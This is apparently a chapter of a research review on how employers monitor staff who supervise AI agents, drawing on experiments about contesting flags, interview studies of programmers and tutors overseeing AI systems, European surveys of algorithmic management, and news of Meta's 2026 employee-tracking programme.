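| Unassisted work | She settles some claims each week without the agent | Little that is new |
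| No output targets | Nobody counts how many claims she settles before lunch | Less than before |

If Ines recorded her reasons, a note saying "burst pipe, confirmed by phone" could help her dispute the flag on her approval. Measuring her review time is close to the practice that got her flagged, though the paper's method would track changes in one person's habits over time instead of flagging approvals under a fixed time limit. Her reading time could still fall simply because she had learned the forms.

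The authors concede that such measurements are "a form of workplace surveillance", that an employer could reuse them in appraisals, and that people adjust their behavior to whatever an employer measures. They do not resolve how to use the measurements despite these problems.

Planted errors measure what the employer cares about more directly than a timer does, but they need large numbers. Suppose the insurer plants ten bad drafts among Ines's claims. A careless handler who misses three errors in ten on average would still catch at least nine about 15% of the time, and a careful one who misses one in ten would miss three or more about 7% of the time. Ten drafts for each of thirty handlers, however, would let the insurer estimate the department's miss rate to within about three or four percentage points, without anyone's name. The staff should know that planted drafts exist, and the software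 would have to stop every one before it reached a claimant.

The simplest proposals, such as giving each person fewer claims and setting no output targets, require no data collection. An employer that starts with the timer and keeps the targets is adopting only the part of the paper that suits it. Proposals that make people think harder also have a drawback, since Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that keep them from relying too much on AI.

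### Feeling fairly treated and getting an error corrected

The right to contest is harder to study, because a procedure can satisfy people without changing any results. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to read about a fictional loan decision. Participants read different versions, which varied in whether the decision came with an explanation, human oversight or a right to contest it, and in whether the loan was for a home or a holiday.

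Participants who got an explanation thought the information was fairer, and those who could contest the decision thought the procedure was fairer. Participants who gave higher ratings on either measure also tended to rate the decision as a whole more highly. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference, or that it mattered whether a home or a holiday was at stake. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it less likely that they selected favourable results.

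In further exploratory results, people tended to feel they had little voice or influence over the outcome even when they could appeal. Adding a human overseer may also have made them see the process as less consistent and more biased. Ines might feel the same if the overseer were a manager known to dislike the agent's critics.

In a later study, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let their homes to holidaymakers, then asked 223 others to judge a city that looked for illegal holiday rentals using either software alone or software and a person together. Adding a person did help, as participants thought the combination more capable and more benevolent than software alone. The kind of model and the source of the data had no clear effect of their own.

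The two results may differ because the people in them did different jobs. In the loan study, the overseer handled only cases in which the software was unsure, so applicants could easily doubt that anyone had looked at their case. People in the 2025 study also thought the process was fairer when they considered the deciders capable and honest. A reviewer who has handled water damage might therefore reassure Ines more than a senior manager who has not.

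Participants in both experiments rated a description and had no wrong decision to correct, so the researchers could not measure whether contesting works. Suppose a monitor raises 100 flags, 90 of them wrong. In one department, every worker can discuss a flag with a manager. Thirty do so, and the manager withdraws nine wrong flags, leaving 81. In another department, nobody can appeal, but an experienced claims handler compares every flag with the full file and withdraws 70 wrong ones, leaving 20. Workers might well prefer the first procedure, even though it leaves more wrong flags on record.

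Perceived fairness still matters, because people who expect no answer don't appeal. But a staff survey about the appeals procedure only measures how people feel about it. To know whether the procedure works, an employer needs to know what share of wrong flags are withdrawn. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects’ Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), by Yurrita and colleagues, lists what people said they would need, beyond a hearing, to contest a decision: help in understanding it, support in contesting it and clarity about who is responsible.

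### What a laboratory leaves out

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. The students earned course credit or a five-dollar gift card, and the people who said they would quit the imaginary call centre did not have to find another job. Ines has to consider her salary before she criticises a monitor, so workers probably object less openly than laboratory studies suggest. They may also quietly evade monitoring more often, because students in an experiment have no reason to evade it.

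The experiments also don't show what happens over time. The theme-park task lasted less than ten minutes, whereas the claim that oversight wears people down is about months of approvals. The effect of monitoring may also fade. König told Scientific American that workers often improve their performance briefly and then return to their routines. Only a study that follows the same reviewers for a long time, and keeps giving them cases with known answers, could separate the effects of boredom from those of experience.

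Surveys that follow workers over time fill part of this gap. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) asked 435 European online workers three times whether they obeyed, altered or resisted the software that monitored them. They argue that these responses depend a good deal on whether workers think the software judges their actions out of context, which is Ines's complaint about the missing phone call. The researchers could not randomly assign workers to monitoring software, so those who already distrusted a platform may have judged its software more harshly.

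Collective action is the hardest to study in a laboratory. Experimenters assign strangers to conditions individually, and strangers cannot elect a works council or meet to compare flags. If researchers tried this inside a single company, the monitored workers would talk to the others, making the comparison unreliable. Researchers would have to assign whole offices instead, and because colleagues in one office resemble each other, each extra person adds less information. With 20 offices of 50 people, and only 5% of the variation in stress lying between offices, 1,000 workers would provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

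An insurer with many branches could still run such a test by introducing its monitor first in a randomly chosen half of them. In Germany, the insurer would need the works council's agreement before starting, and the council could ask for the number of flags withdrawn as well as the number of claims settled.

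## Interviews and field studies with people who supervise AI systems

Programmers, tutors and bank staff already supervise AI systems or are responsible for those systems' decisions, and researchers have begun to interview and observe them. Unlike most volunteers in experiments on human reviewers, these people face real deadlines, and the work can affect their careers. But the main studies of oversight have fewer than twenty participants each, so they are better evidence of how people do this work than of how common each practice is.

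### How programmers oversee their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 programmers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, wanted experienced users because whatever experts find hard is probably harder for everyone else.

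Programmers did much of their supervision before an agent started. They wrote files of standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, or confined it to an isolated test environment. The researchers call this a priori control. Some programmers spent a long time on this, while others kept the default settings. One used an agent that another team had installed and did not know who had chosen its model. Several felt they had little control over what an agent actually did.

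The next step was co-planning, in which the programmer and the agent draft a plan and the programmer divides the job into pieces small enough to test separately. It is hard to know how much to spell out. An agent fills any gap in its instructions with a guess, which may not fit the rest of the project, but explaining everything may take as much work as writing the code.

Programmers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never read its reasoning text as it appeared. They noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One found that an agent seldom recovered from a mistake halfway through, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

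The programmers talked most about reviewing the finished work. One read and approved every line of serious code, because colleagues would rely on their knowledge of it in meetings. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Programmers found it slow to read code they had not written, and after each correction they had to read it all again in case the agent had changed something else.

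An employer that judged these programmers by their agents' traces would see only some of this work. The last column below is an inference, since the researchers did not examine traces.

| Form of oversight | What programmers do | What a trace would probably contain |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Set limits and write standing instructions | The instructions, but not the time spent improving them |
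| Co-planning | Draft a plan and divide up the task | Nearly everything, because they type it to the agent |
| Real-time monitoring | Watch the agent and stop it if necessary | Only the interruptions |
| Later review | Read the result and test it | The approval, and any tests they ran through the agent |

Twelve of the 17 programmers work at Microsoft, as the researchers do, because people elsewhere worried about confidentiality agreements. The 12 were on separate teams, and the other five described similar experiences. But Microsoft sells coding agents, so some participants may have held back criticism. Most participants also had generous computing budgets. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, which partly explains why the answers fit so neatly into stages. The tasks were fairly small, which may be why so few people watched their agents work.

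### The shortcuts

The programmers had more code to review than they could comfortably read, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts they used.

Mitchell and colleagues also mention two of these: assuming that the agent had followed its plan, and treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One programmer argued that if people wrote good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. But an agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same misunderstanding into each.

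Many skimmed, looking at function names or the agent's summary of its changes. One asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through the program and checked that instead.

The last shortcut was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One programmer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. This shortcut seems the most worrying because people check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. Another participant gave the same instructions to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake.

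Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce work faster than anyone can read it, and they want a debate about which are acceptable. Their position seems fair to the programmers, but the study did not measure how many mistakes each shortcut let through, so nobody can yet say which are good enough.

### Tutors who read other people's chats

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors at a German university whose job was to read students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. Their role resembles that of the checkers who read Ines's sessions at her company. The study used action research, in which researchers try to improve the situation they are studying and observe what changes.

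The assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

The tutors could cope with the workload and felt free to work in their own way, but they found the job repetitive and were unsure whether it mattered. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. The researchers changed the assistant's instructions only once in response to the comments, so for most of the term the tutors saw no result from their work.

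They also didn't know what standard to apply. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat but not in another. Two analysts could also judge Ines's session differently, as could one analyst reading it on two different days.

In week nine the researchers introduced a new interface that let tutors choose which conversations to review, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other, message students, and receive comments on their own reviews. Tutors liked the filter for choosing conversations and the sharing feature best, and they reported feeling more competent in the questionnaires. But all except one rated the task as sociable as before or less so, perhaps because sharing with each other made them notice how little contact they had with students.

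Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface is not enough if reviewers cannot see what becomes of their comments, or if nobody with authority has decided how the system should behave. Without that decision, whoever reviews a conversation makes the rule. A monitoring team has the same problem if nobody has decided what counts as a careless approval.

The students had several protections that Ines may lack. The university told them in advance that tutors would read their chats, removed their names from the transcripts and let them refuse or withdraw consent. Even so, the researchers learned that tutors had passed anonymised conversations to one another through private channels before the sharing feature existed. The tutors may well have wanted advice, or company in a dull job. If an employer gives its security analysts no approved way to discuss difficult sessions, they may share Ines's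 sessions privately too.

The researchers point out that tutors' wish for more contact with students conflicts with students' privacy, since closer contact would expose more about each student. The study is also limited to eight people on one course, who used the new interface for only about three weeks. Most of the changes were introduced together, so their effects are hard to separate. The tutors were also reviewing an assistant, and no student could lose a job over what they wrote.

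### Answering for a decision the software made

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) studied workers who are subject to a system's decisions. Min Kyung Lee, one of the three researchers, also led the 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers. The team interviewed 16 people in the United States: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in a group they called management, which included restaurant scheduling and recruitment. They interviewed each participant at work for about an hour and a half, and the participant demonstrated the system they used.

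The researchers found that the systems took three roles, and that workers needed different things from each.

| Role of the AI | Who decides and who answers | What workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, such as software that suggests diagnoses | The doctor does both | Warnings about when it is unreliable, with detail suited to their experience |
| Arbiter, such as software that approves loans | The software decides, and the banker answers to the customer | Reasons they could pass on, and a way to correct a decision that missed something |
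| Manager, such as software that assigns shifts | Workers are expected to follow the software and must justify departing from it | A way to inspect and dispute patterns over time, and people to ask |

A loan officer described two customers in very similar situations. One was approved and the other refused, and the officer could offer the second little more than an apology. Two branch managers had seen refusals after bankruptcies caused by medical bills or natural disasters. They thought the system had failed to account for important circumstances, but they had few ways to give it that feedback.

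When software acted as the manager, explaining a single decision was of little use to workers. One worker at a restaurant chain wanted to know why a colleague was "always, always at the bar", which one day's schedule can't explain. Similarly, Ines might accept one flag from a monitor and still have good reason to ask why people who read reports on paper get most of the flags. Workers also missed the conversations with managers and colleagues that the software had replaced, because they used to learn the job and negotiate exceptions through them.

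Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers are still held accountable for outcomes that software now decides. The clearest example is the bank, where customers ask staff why their loans were refused.

Each AI role appeared mainly in one kind of work, so the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether these needs come from the AI's role or from the occupation. Many of the systems were also older scheduling or credit software, which would not count as AI agents here. The interviews predate today's agents, since a second part of the same sessions, on designing explanations, was published in 2024.

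The distinction still helps to describe Ines's job. Her agent is formally an assistant, because she can change its drafts. But a recruiter in the study said that once the AI has made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". If Ines's manager asks about her corrections but never about the drafts she accepts, her agent has moved some way toward the manager role without any change to its software. Traces may encourage this, because only the corrections stand out in the log.

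### Supervisors with less authority

The manager who reads Ines's flags may have the same problem. *Caught in the Loop* (Özdemir, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) argues that algorithmic management disempowers frontline supervisors. Lee and colleagues compare their own findings with that paper and write that those supervisors "absorb accountability for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest".

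Ines's manager may agree that 44 seconds was long enough but be unable to remove the flag or change the one-minute limit. He may also have to explain to his own superiors why his team has so many flags. In that case, if she challenged the flag with him, he would sympathize but the record would stay the same.

In *A Taxonomy Of Algorithmic Co-Supervision*, three of the same researchers, Özdemir, Alizadeh and Benlian (2026), analysed 14 workplaces where supervisors and software jointly direct, evaluate and discipline workers. They classified these arrangements by how supervisors and software share control and how they exercise it.

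In their warehouse study *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson describe managers who still intervened and made decisions, working closely with the tracking software. They call this "conditional algorithmic management", and it contradicts theorists who expected warehouse managers to have no decisions left to make.

Both findings may be right, because a supervisor can have a lot of power over staff and very little over the software. Warehouse managers who interpret the data for workers still have discretion, and a worker can ask them to use it in the worker's favor. But they may also use it against the worker and then present the result as the system's decision. Before Ines takes her complaint to her manager, she would need to know which decisions he can change.

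### Distrust before AI agents

Workers worried about monitoring software well before office staff had AI agents to supervise. For *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), Sum, Shi and Fox found 783 relevant posts in nine Reddit forums about work from 2019 to 2022, when remote work spread. They analysed 200 of the posts and interviewed 10 employees and managers.

Workers often did not know what the software collected or how their employers used it. They said it caused stress, made them less productive and raised their risk of disciplinary action. They also thought it made managers more suspicious, so employers who bought it because they distrusted their staff could come to distrust them more.

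The paper takes its title from a post about employers that compare each worker with the average. Suppose half of Ines's department settles 16 claims a day and the other half 24, so the average is 20. The slower half speeds up to 20 to avoid a warning, which raises the average to 22 and leaves them below it again.

Workers responded by sharing complaints with others, hiding information from the software or distorting it, deliberately working slowly, or quitting. Reddit let them compare experiences across companies, but this fell far short of bargaining. Sum and colleagues conclude that this reliance on individual tactics shows how little power the workers had, and call for workers to lead the design of tools and policy.

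The sample leans towards unhappy workers. Of the 200 posts, 78 came from two forums with a political slant, and the researchers left out posts with fewer comments than was typical. People content with their employer's monitoring also have less reason to write about it. The study therefore describes workers' distrust but can't be used to estimate how widespread it is.

### What an approval proves

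The three studies of people who oversee AI systems or answer for their decisions draw different lessons about accountability. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect a conflict between laws that demand human oversight and the shortcuts people use to keep up. They think employers must ensure that staff understand an agent's actions well enough to resist its mistakes. Faas and colleagues want someone to be responsible for the standard that reviewers apply. Lee and colleagues want organisations to decide, before they introduce a system, where it sits in the chain of decisions and who will answer for its output.

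None of the three teams studied an employer that used traces to judge the agents' supervisors, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. A trace can make an approval look like proof that someone checked the work. With eleven claims left at 10:42 and lunch at 12:30, Ines has just under ten minutes for each. Reading a thirty-page file at a minute a page would take half an hour, so she can finish on time only if she relies on the agent's summary for most of the claims. If a summary leaves something out, the record will still list her as the approver, which will put her in the moral crumple zone.

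Faas and colleagues distinguish an overseer, who stands outside a process and can correct it, from a person who must approve every output and is part of the process. They take this distinction from earlier work by Johann Laux and Kevin Baum, who is a member of their team. If the person approving outputs does so as a matter of routine, the approval provides no oversight. Ines's employer might therefore have thousands of recorded approvals but very little oversight.

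An employer could decide in advance which shortcuts it accepts, so that everyone knows how much checking an approval involved. For example, it might let handlers approve claims under €500 after reading only the summary, and require them to read the full file for larger claims. A mistake in a €300 claim would then result from the employer's rule, and the handler would not have to defend it. The approval button could also let handlers record what they relied on, such as the summary, the full file or a phone call.

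That would be one more record about Ines, and it would be accurate only if she could safely tell the truth.

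## Surveys of employers and workers

Field studies with a dozen or so participants are too small to show how common monitoring is, but public bodies have surveyed tens of thousands of managers and workers. The surveys covered algorithmic management in general, not AI agents. Estimates of how far it had spread in Europe by 2024 range from 14.5% of firms to 79%.

### What managers report

The higher estimate comes from *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, which the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published in early 2025. Between June and August 2024, its researchers surveyed mid-level managers at 6,047 firms with 20 or more employees. The survey counted a firm as using algorithmic management if it used software for any of 15 purposes, such as allocating shifts, tracking working time or keeping a leaderboard of staff.

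| Share of firms with software that | United States | Four EU countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| does any of the 15 | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| instructs workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitors workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluates workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

The EU column combines France (81%), Germany and Spain (78% each) and Italy (76%). It counts a firm even if the firm's only tool is a program that records working hours. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firm had at least ten of the 15 tools, whereas most European firms had three to five.

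The tools closest to Ines's situation are much rarer in Europe. De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament, give the OECD's figures for each kind of monitoring. In the four EU countries, 44% of firms tracked working time, but only 15% tracked the speed of work, and 6% the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails. (The study also says that 33% of European firms use basic monitoring tools. That cannot be right if 44% track working time, and the OECD's own figure for monitoring is 67%.)

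Managers who used the software mostly liked it, and 60% said it improved their decisions. Yet nearly two-thirds had at least one concern, according to the OECD. The most common concern, shared by 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable when the software led to a wrong decision. Also, 27% could not follow its logic, and the same share thought it did too little to protect workers' health.

### Four estimates for one year

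De Micheli and colleagues compared the OECD survey with three others from 2024. Each covered all 27 EU countries.

| Survey | Who answered | What they answered about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey | Workers | Whether a computer program monitors their performance, allocates their tasks or sets their hours | 42.3% of workers |
| Eurobarometer | Workers | Whether their workplace uses digital tools for any of six functions, including hiring and safety | 51.3% of workers |
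| ESENER, on health and safety | The person who knows most about safety, in workplaces with five or more staff | Whether machines, systems or computers allocate work or monitor performance | 14.5% of firms |
| OECD | Mid-level managers in firms with 20 or more staff | Whether software serves any of 15 purposes | 79% of firms in four countries |

Some of these gaps are easy to explain. The smallest firms use such software less, and ESENER includes many of them. A tool may also exist in a workplace without affecting everyone there, which should make the Eurobarometer figure higher than the one for workers' own jobs. But the surveys also disagree on which countries have the most algorithmic management. In Denmark, 70.1% of workers reported it in the working conditions survey, the highest share in the EU, while the Eurobarometer figure was 47%, below the EU average. In Germany, 16.5% of firms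 used algorithmic management according to ESENER and 78% according to the OECD.

Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) gives different figures from the same data, the working conditions survey that Eurofound, an EU agency, runs itself. It reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of employees, allocates tasks to 18% and sets the hours of 10%. Those shares add up to 47%, so if 42.3% of workers are affected, as the Parliament's study reports, fewer than one in twenty can be subject to more than one of the three. That seems unlikely, because the same software often does several of these things. The Parliament's study probably counted answers that Eurofound left out. Eurofound's 19% is more useful for questions about monitoring, because the 42.3% includes people whose software only hands out tasks or shifts.

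Surveys of firms and surveys of workers can give very different figures and both be correct. The OECD found algorithmic management in 90% of American firms, while the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024), a research organisation, found that automated management of tasks and schedules affected about a third of working adults in the United States. If 90% of firms used such tools and the tools covered 37% of their staff, a third of all workers would be affected.

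News reports often leave out these distinctions. Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, cites a study for the European Commission estimating that a quarter of workplaces use algorithms or AI for decisions managers used to make. A picture caption in the same article gives the figure as eight in ten for European companies that manage staff with automated tools, but that is the OECD's result for four countries.

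Large employers use more of this software than small ones according to the working conditions survey and ESENER, but in the OECD survey only France shows that pattern, while Germany, Italy and Spain show little difference. Ines's job is likely to involve such software, since 69% of workers in financial services and 55% of clerical workers reported algorithmic management in the working conditions survey. So did 47% of workers with a union or safety representative, compared with 32% of those without. De Micheli and colleagues attribute this to workplaces with representatives being larger and more formal. Many of the affected workers therefore already have somebody who could raise a complaint.

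### Monitoring that workers know about

The most detailed survey of workers is AIM-WORK, run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Interviewers telephoned 70,316 people aged 16 to 64 in all 27 EU countries between October 2024 and January 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

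| What the employer monitors digitally | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| Working hours | 37% |
| Entry, exit or movement, for example with a swipe card | 36% |
| Activity, through cameras | 14% |
| Internet use | 14% |
| Calls or emails | 12% |
| Keystrokes, screen or document use | 11% |
| Social media profiles or public online activity | 7% |

Most of this monitoring is electronic timekeeping. About one worker in nine is monitored on what they type, open and send, which is the kind of monitoring most like an agent's trace. Bank tellers reported this kind more than twice as often as the average worker, and claims handlers may well be similar.

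The figures here also depend on wording. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a summary of the same survey, reports that software automatically allocates the hours of 24% of workers. Eurofound's figure for programs that determine working hours is 10%.

### How many are told, consulted or able to appeal

In the AIM-WORK survey, roughly half of the workers who reported digital monitoring said their employer had explicitly told them about it. The share was above 60% in Czechia, Slovakia and Poland, where monitoring is common, and below half in Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands, where it is less common.

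The true share of monitored workers whose employers informed them is probably lower, because people who don't know about the monitoring can't report it. Suppose an employer monitors 60 workers and 40 of them know, 20 because the employer told them. A survey would find that the employer had informed half of the monitored workers, when it had informed only a third. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues acknowledge that unaware workers may make monitoring look rarer than it is.

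In a survey of 1,395 people reported in *Algorithmic Management* (Holubová, 2022), a third knew that their workplace used algorithmic management tools, a third believed it did not, and the rest didn't know. UNI Europa, a federation of service unions, ran the survey with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation (UNI Europa, *Algorithmic management*). The respondents may therefore have been more interested in the subject than most workers, in which case the share of all workers who don't know could be higher.

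Almost two-thirds of the managers surveyed by the OECD said that their firm consulted workers or their representatives about the software. But Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told Desmarais that employers often introduce new ways of measuring performance without informing unions or workers. Jarc added that many unions lack the expertise to negotiate about algorithms, and UNI Europa counted only 23 collective agreements in Europe that mention algorithmic management. These accounts are hard to compare because Jarc speaks for one side, managers can count a single staff meeting as consultation, and nobody asked both sides in the same firms.

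None of these surveys shows how many workers can appeal. In the OECD survey, nearly 90% of managers reported that their firm had at least one safeguard. Complaint channels counted as a safeguard, but so did guidelines, the most common kind, which give workers nobody to appeal to. The closest figure is still from the British union survey that Atkinson and Collins cite, in which 21% of workers were confident of an effective challenge.

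### Honest answers that disagree

Employers' and workers' survey answers would differ even if everyone told the truth. In a hypothetical survey of Ines's company, the personnel manager says the company does not track the speed of work, because nobody there ever decided to. The security analyst, whom the survey did not contact, knows that the agent platform stores the time of every click. Ines answers that she doesn't know. Petra, who has never used an agent, answers that no software evaluates her work, although an agent has marked her call notes as incomplete.

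Adams-Prassl warns in a brief that managers may not always understand what the technology they buy can do. According to De Micheli and colleagues, many managers believe that their staff know about the software, while surveys of workers suggest that a substantial number do not. De Micheli and colleagues also found firms reluctant to share their experiences, partly because of confidentiality.

Workers can also overreport monitoring. Someone who logs in to a system every morning may assume that a manager reads the log when nobody does. Underreporting and overreporting push the figures in opposite directions, and no survey shows which is larger. Information Age reports that an Australian university institute said in a report that most workers don't know the true extent of their surveillance, but this is the institute's judgement, not a survey result.

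### Testimony and opinion

*Bossware Comes to California*, an October 2026 report by research and labour organisations, collects testimony from 25 workers. According to Lansing, they came from healthcare, warehousing, software engineering, cleaning, sanitation and hospitality. The report names dozens of monitoring products and describes some that follow workers outside working hours or try to read their emotions. The testimony can show that a practice exists, how it works and how it affects someone, but not how common it is. Lansing's summary that such software is "widespread across industries" fits the range of jobs but goes beyond what so few accounts can establish. The coalition behind the report also wants change, which gives it a reason to choose the worst cases.

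In a 2026 survey commissioned by Owl Labs, which sells video-conferencing equipment, 58% of workers believed that their employer monitored them with AI, and 82% wanted the law to require employers to disclose it. TechRadar covered the subject in *Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI* (Cawley, 2026). Vendors usually commission surveys in the hope of publicity, so these figures deserve less weight than a public body's. The 58% figure also reflects suspicion, since workers can rarely tell whether the software that monitors them contains AI. The 82% figure does not have this problem, because people can accurately report what they want without knowing anything about their employer's software. By comparison, roughly half of monitored workers in the EU said their employer had told them about the monitoring, though the two surveys asked different people.

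### What a survey of agent monitoring would have to ask

None of the surveys described here covers the monitoring of AI agents. Agents do not appear in the OECD's 15 purposes, AIM-WORK's list of monitoring methods or Eurofound's three functions. Interviews for the large surveys had ended by January 2025, when few offices had agents to monitor.

AIM-WORK found that 30% of EU workers had used an AI tool for work in the previous 12 months, most often ChatGPT. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues think that most of this use was on workers' own initiative, in many cases on their own devices. Employers would have no record of such use, so the figure does not show how many workers have their AI sessions recorded. The survey also had no obvious answer option for workers whose employers stored their prompts.

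A useful survey would put matching questions to the employer and to its staff.

| Question for the employer | Question for workers | What a mismatch would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Do you store what staff type to agents, and for how long? | Does your employer keep what you type to an agent? | A record that staff don't know about |
| Can anyone see an agent's activity under a worker's name? | Could your manager read your sessions? | Unknown access, or unfounded fear |
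| Have you used these records in appraisals or discipline? | Has anyone used such a record to rate, question or warn you? | Security data that managers have reused |
| Does an agent or monitor assess people who don't use agents? | Has software assessed your work? | People in Petra's position |
| Did you consult staff before you switched the monitor on? | Did anyone ask you or your representatives? | Consultation that reached nobody |
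| How many flags did workers dispute, and how many did you withdraw? | If you disputed a flag, did a person reply, and did the result change? | An appeal that exists on paper |

The employer's answers should come from whoever administers the agent platform, ideally with its settings open, because a personnel manager may never have seen them. Workers need a separate "I don't know" option and a promise that their employer will not see their replies. Researchers should also interview both sides in the same companies, so that they do not again compare one firm's managers with another firm's staff.

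If one worker in twenty operates an agent, a survey of 2,000 people from the whole workforce would reach only about 100 operators, and a result of 50% among them could be wrong by ten percentage points either way. Researchers could instead sample workers at firms that use agents, making sure to include reviewers like Tomas and people like Petra, whom a list of the agent's users would miss.

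## Case reports of workplace disputes over AI monitoring

Until there is such a survey, news reports of individual disputes are the best public evidence of how workers and employers argue over AI monitoring. The most detailed reports are about Meta, where staff fought a programme that recorded them, and later sued over layoffs.

### Recording people to build agents

In April 2026 Meta told its staff about the Model Capability Initiative. Under the programme, software on all US employees' work computers would log every mouse movement, click and keystroke and take periodic screenshots, according to Reuters reporting that Carolan summarises. Meta had launched the programme in its AI unit earlier that year (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026).

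Meta wanted the recordings as training data for agents. It said in its announcement that AI models were good at research and coding but still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus. In a statement reported in Khaleej Times' *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices* (2026), the company added that "our models need real examples of how people actually use them".

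Meta was therefore watching people to build agents, whereas Ines's employer watches an agent and records her in the process. Her employer could so delete the time she opened each draft and still check what the agent did. Meta couldn't stop recording mouse movements without giving up the programme, because it wanted the movements themselves.

When Meta employees asked to opt out, they were told, "No, there is no opt-out on your work-provided laptop." An opt-out, however, would probably have harmed Meta less than it would harm an insurer. A model needs many examples, but they don't have to come from every employee. If Ines's employer let handlers opt out of its agent logs, an attacker could work through the accounts that had no log. Volunteers may use computers differently from other staff, which is a reason to record everyone, but Meta could have paid a varied group to take part.

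Meta did not install the software for staff in Europe, and Carolan writes that EU privacy law doesn't permit such tracking. European employees were thus exempt before the programme began, without needing a petition.

Meta told US staff that it had safeguards for sensitive data on their screens and would not use the recordings to manage performance. Employees still worried that the software could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that the data would help build AI systems to replace them. Neither assurance addresses that fear, because an agent would learn to do their work even from perfectly anonymous recordings. Carolan calls this "captured capital", the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa's term for worker data that firms take without real consent and use to automate jobs.

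### Flyers, pauses and exposed data

On 12 May, employees left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on toilet paper dispensers. The flyers read, "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" and pointed to a petition against the programme. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that the flyers appeared in at least five US offices, about a week before Meta was due to lay off a tenth of its workforce. Both the flyers and the petition cited the National Labor Relations Act's protection for workers who organise.

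Some Meta employees in Britain began recruiting for a union, United Tech and Allied Workers, although the tracking covered only US staff. One of them, in London, told Bansal that colleagues had long accepted the risk of losing their jobs in return for high pay, but that changes including "invasive monitoring" had made them ready to organise.

Meta made its first concession in early June, when it let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also request a permanent exclusion, but Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. The organisers told Meta they wanted the programme scrapped "entirely, immediately, forever".

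The pauses were a weak safeguard. To keep a whole eight-hour day unrecorded, an employee would have needed 16 of them, if Meta allowed them back to back. Pausing also protected only private moments that employees could anticipate, such as opening an immigration form, and not a colleague's unexpected message about a miscarriage.

Meta halted the programme on 22 June. The same day, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported that the programme had let the whole company see sensitive data. A Meta engineer had discovered that this data included private conversations and was open to people across the company. Meta's spokesperson said there was "no indication at this time" that any employee had improperly accessed data (Geo News, *Meta suspends controversial worker monitoring program*, 2026).

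The engineer's discovery and Meta's statement are compatible, because data can be open to everyone without anyone having looked at it. Meta would need a log of who opened which data to know whether anyone had. One employee in the protest said that managers had failed to acknowledge "the risk workers raised". The criticism seems fair even if nobody looked, since employees had warned that the recordings would contain sensitive material and Meta had told them it had safeguards.

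In mid-September the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, according to Business Standard, and Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if it resumed. By then, more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition. Meta had not explained how it used the data it had already collected, or whether it had trained any models on them. Employees may be able to refuse future recordings and still never learn what happened to those from April to June. If Meta did train a model on those recordings, deleting them would not remove their effect on the model.

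| Step | What it gave workers | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, April | Knowledge of what Meta recorded and why | Meta's own decision |
| Exclusion of European staff, April | A complete limit for them | EU privacy law |
| Petition, May | A collective challenge that nobody had to answer | Workers' own organising |
| 30-minute pauses, June | A brief limit | The protest |
| Permanent exclusion on request, June | A limit if Meta agreed | The protest |
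| Suspension, 22 June | A limit for everyone | The data exposure |
| Optional participation if the programme returns | A promised limit | The protest, the exposure or both |

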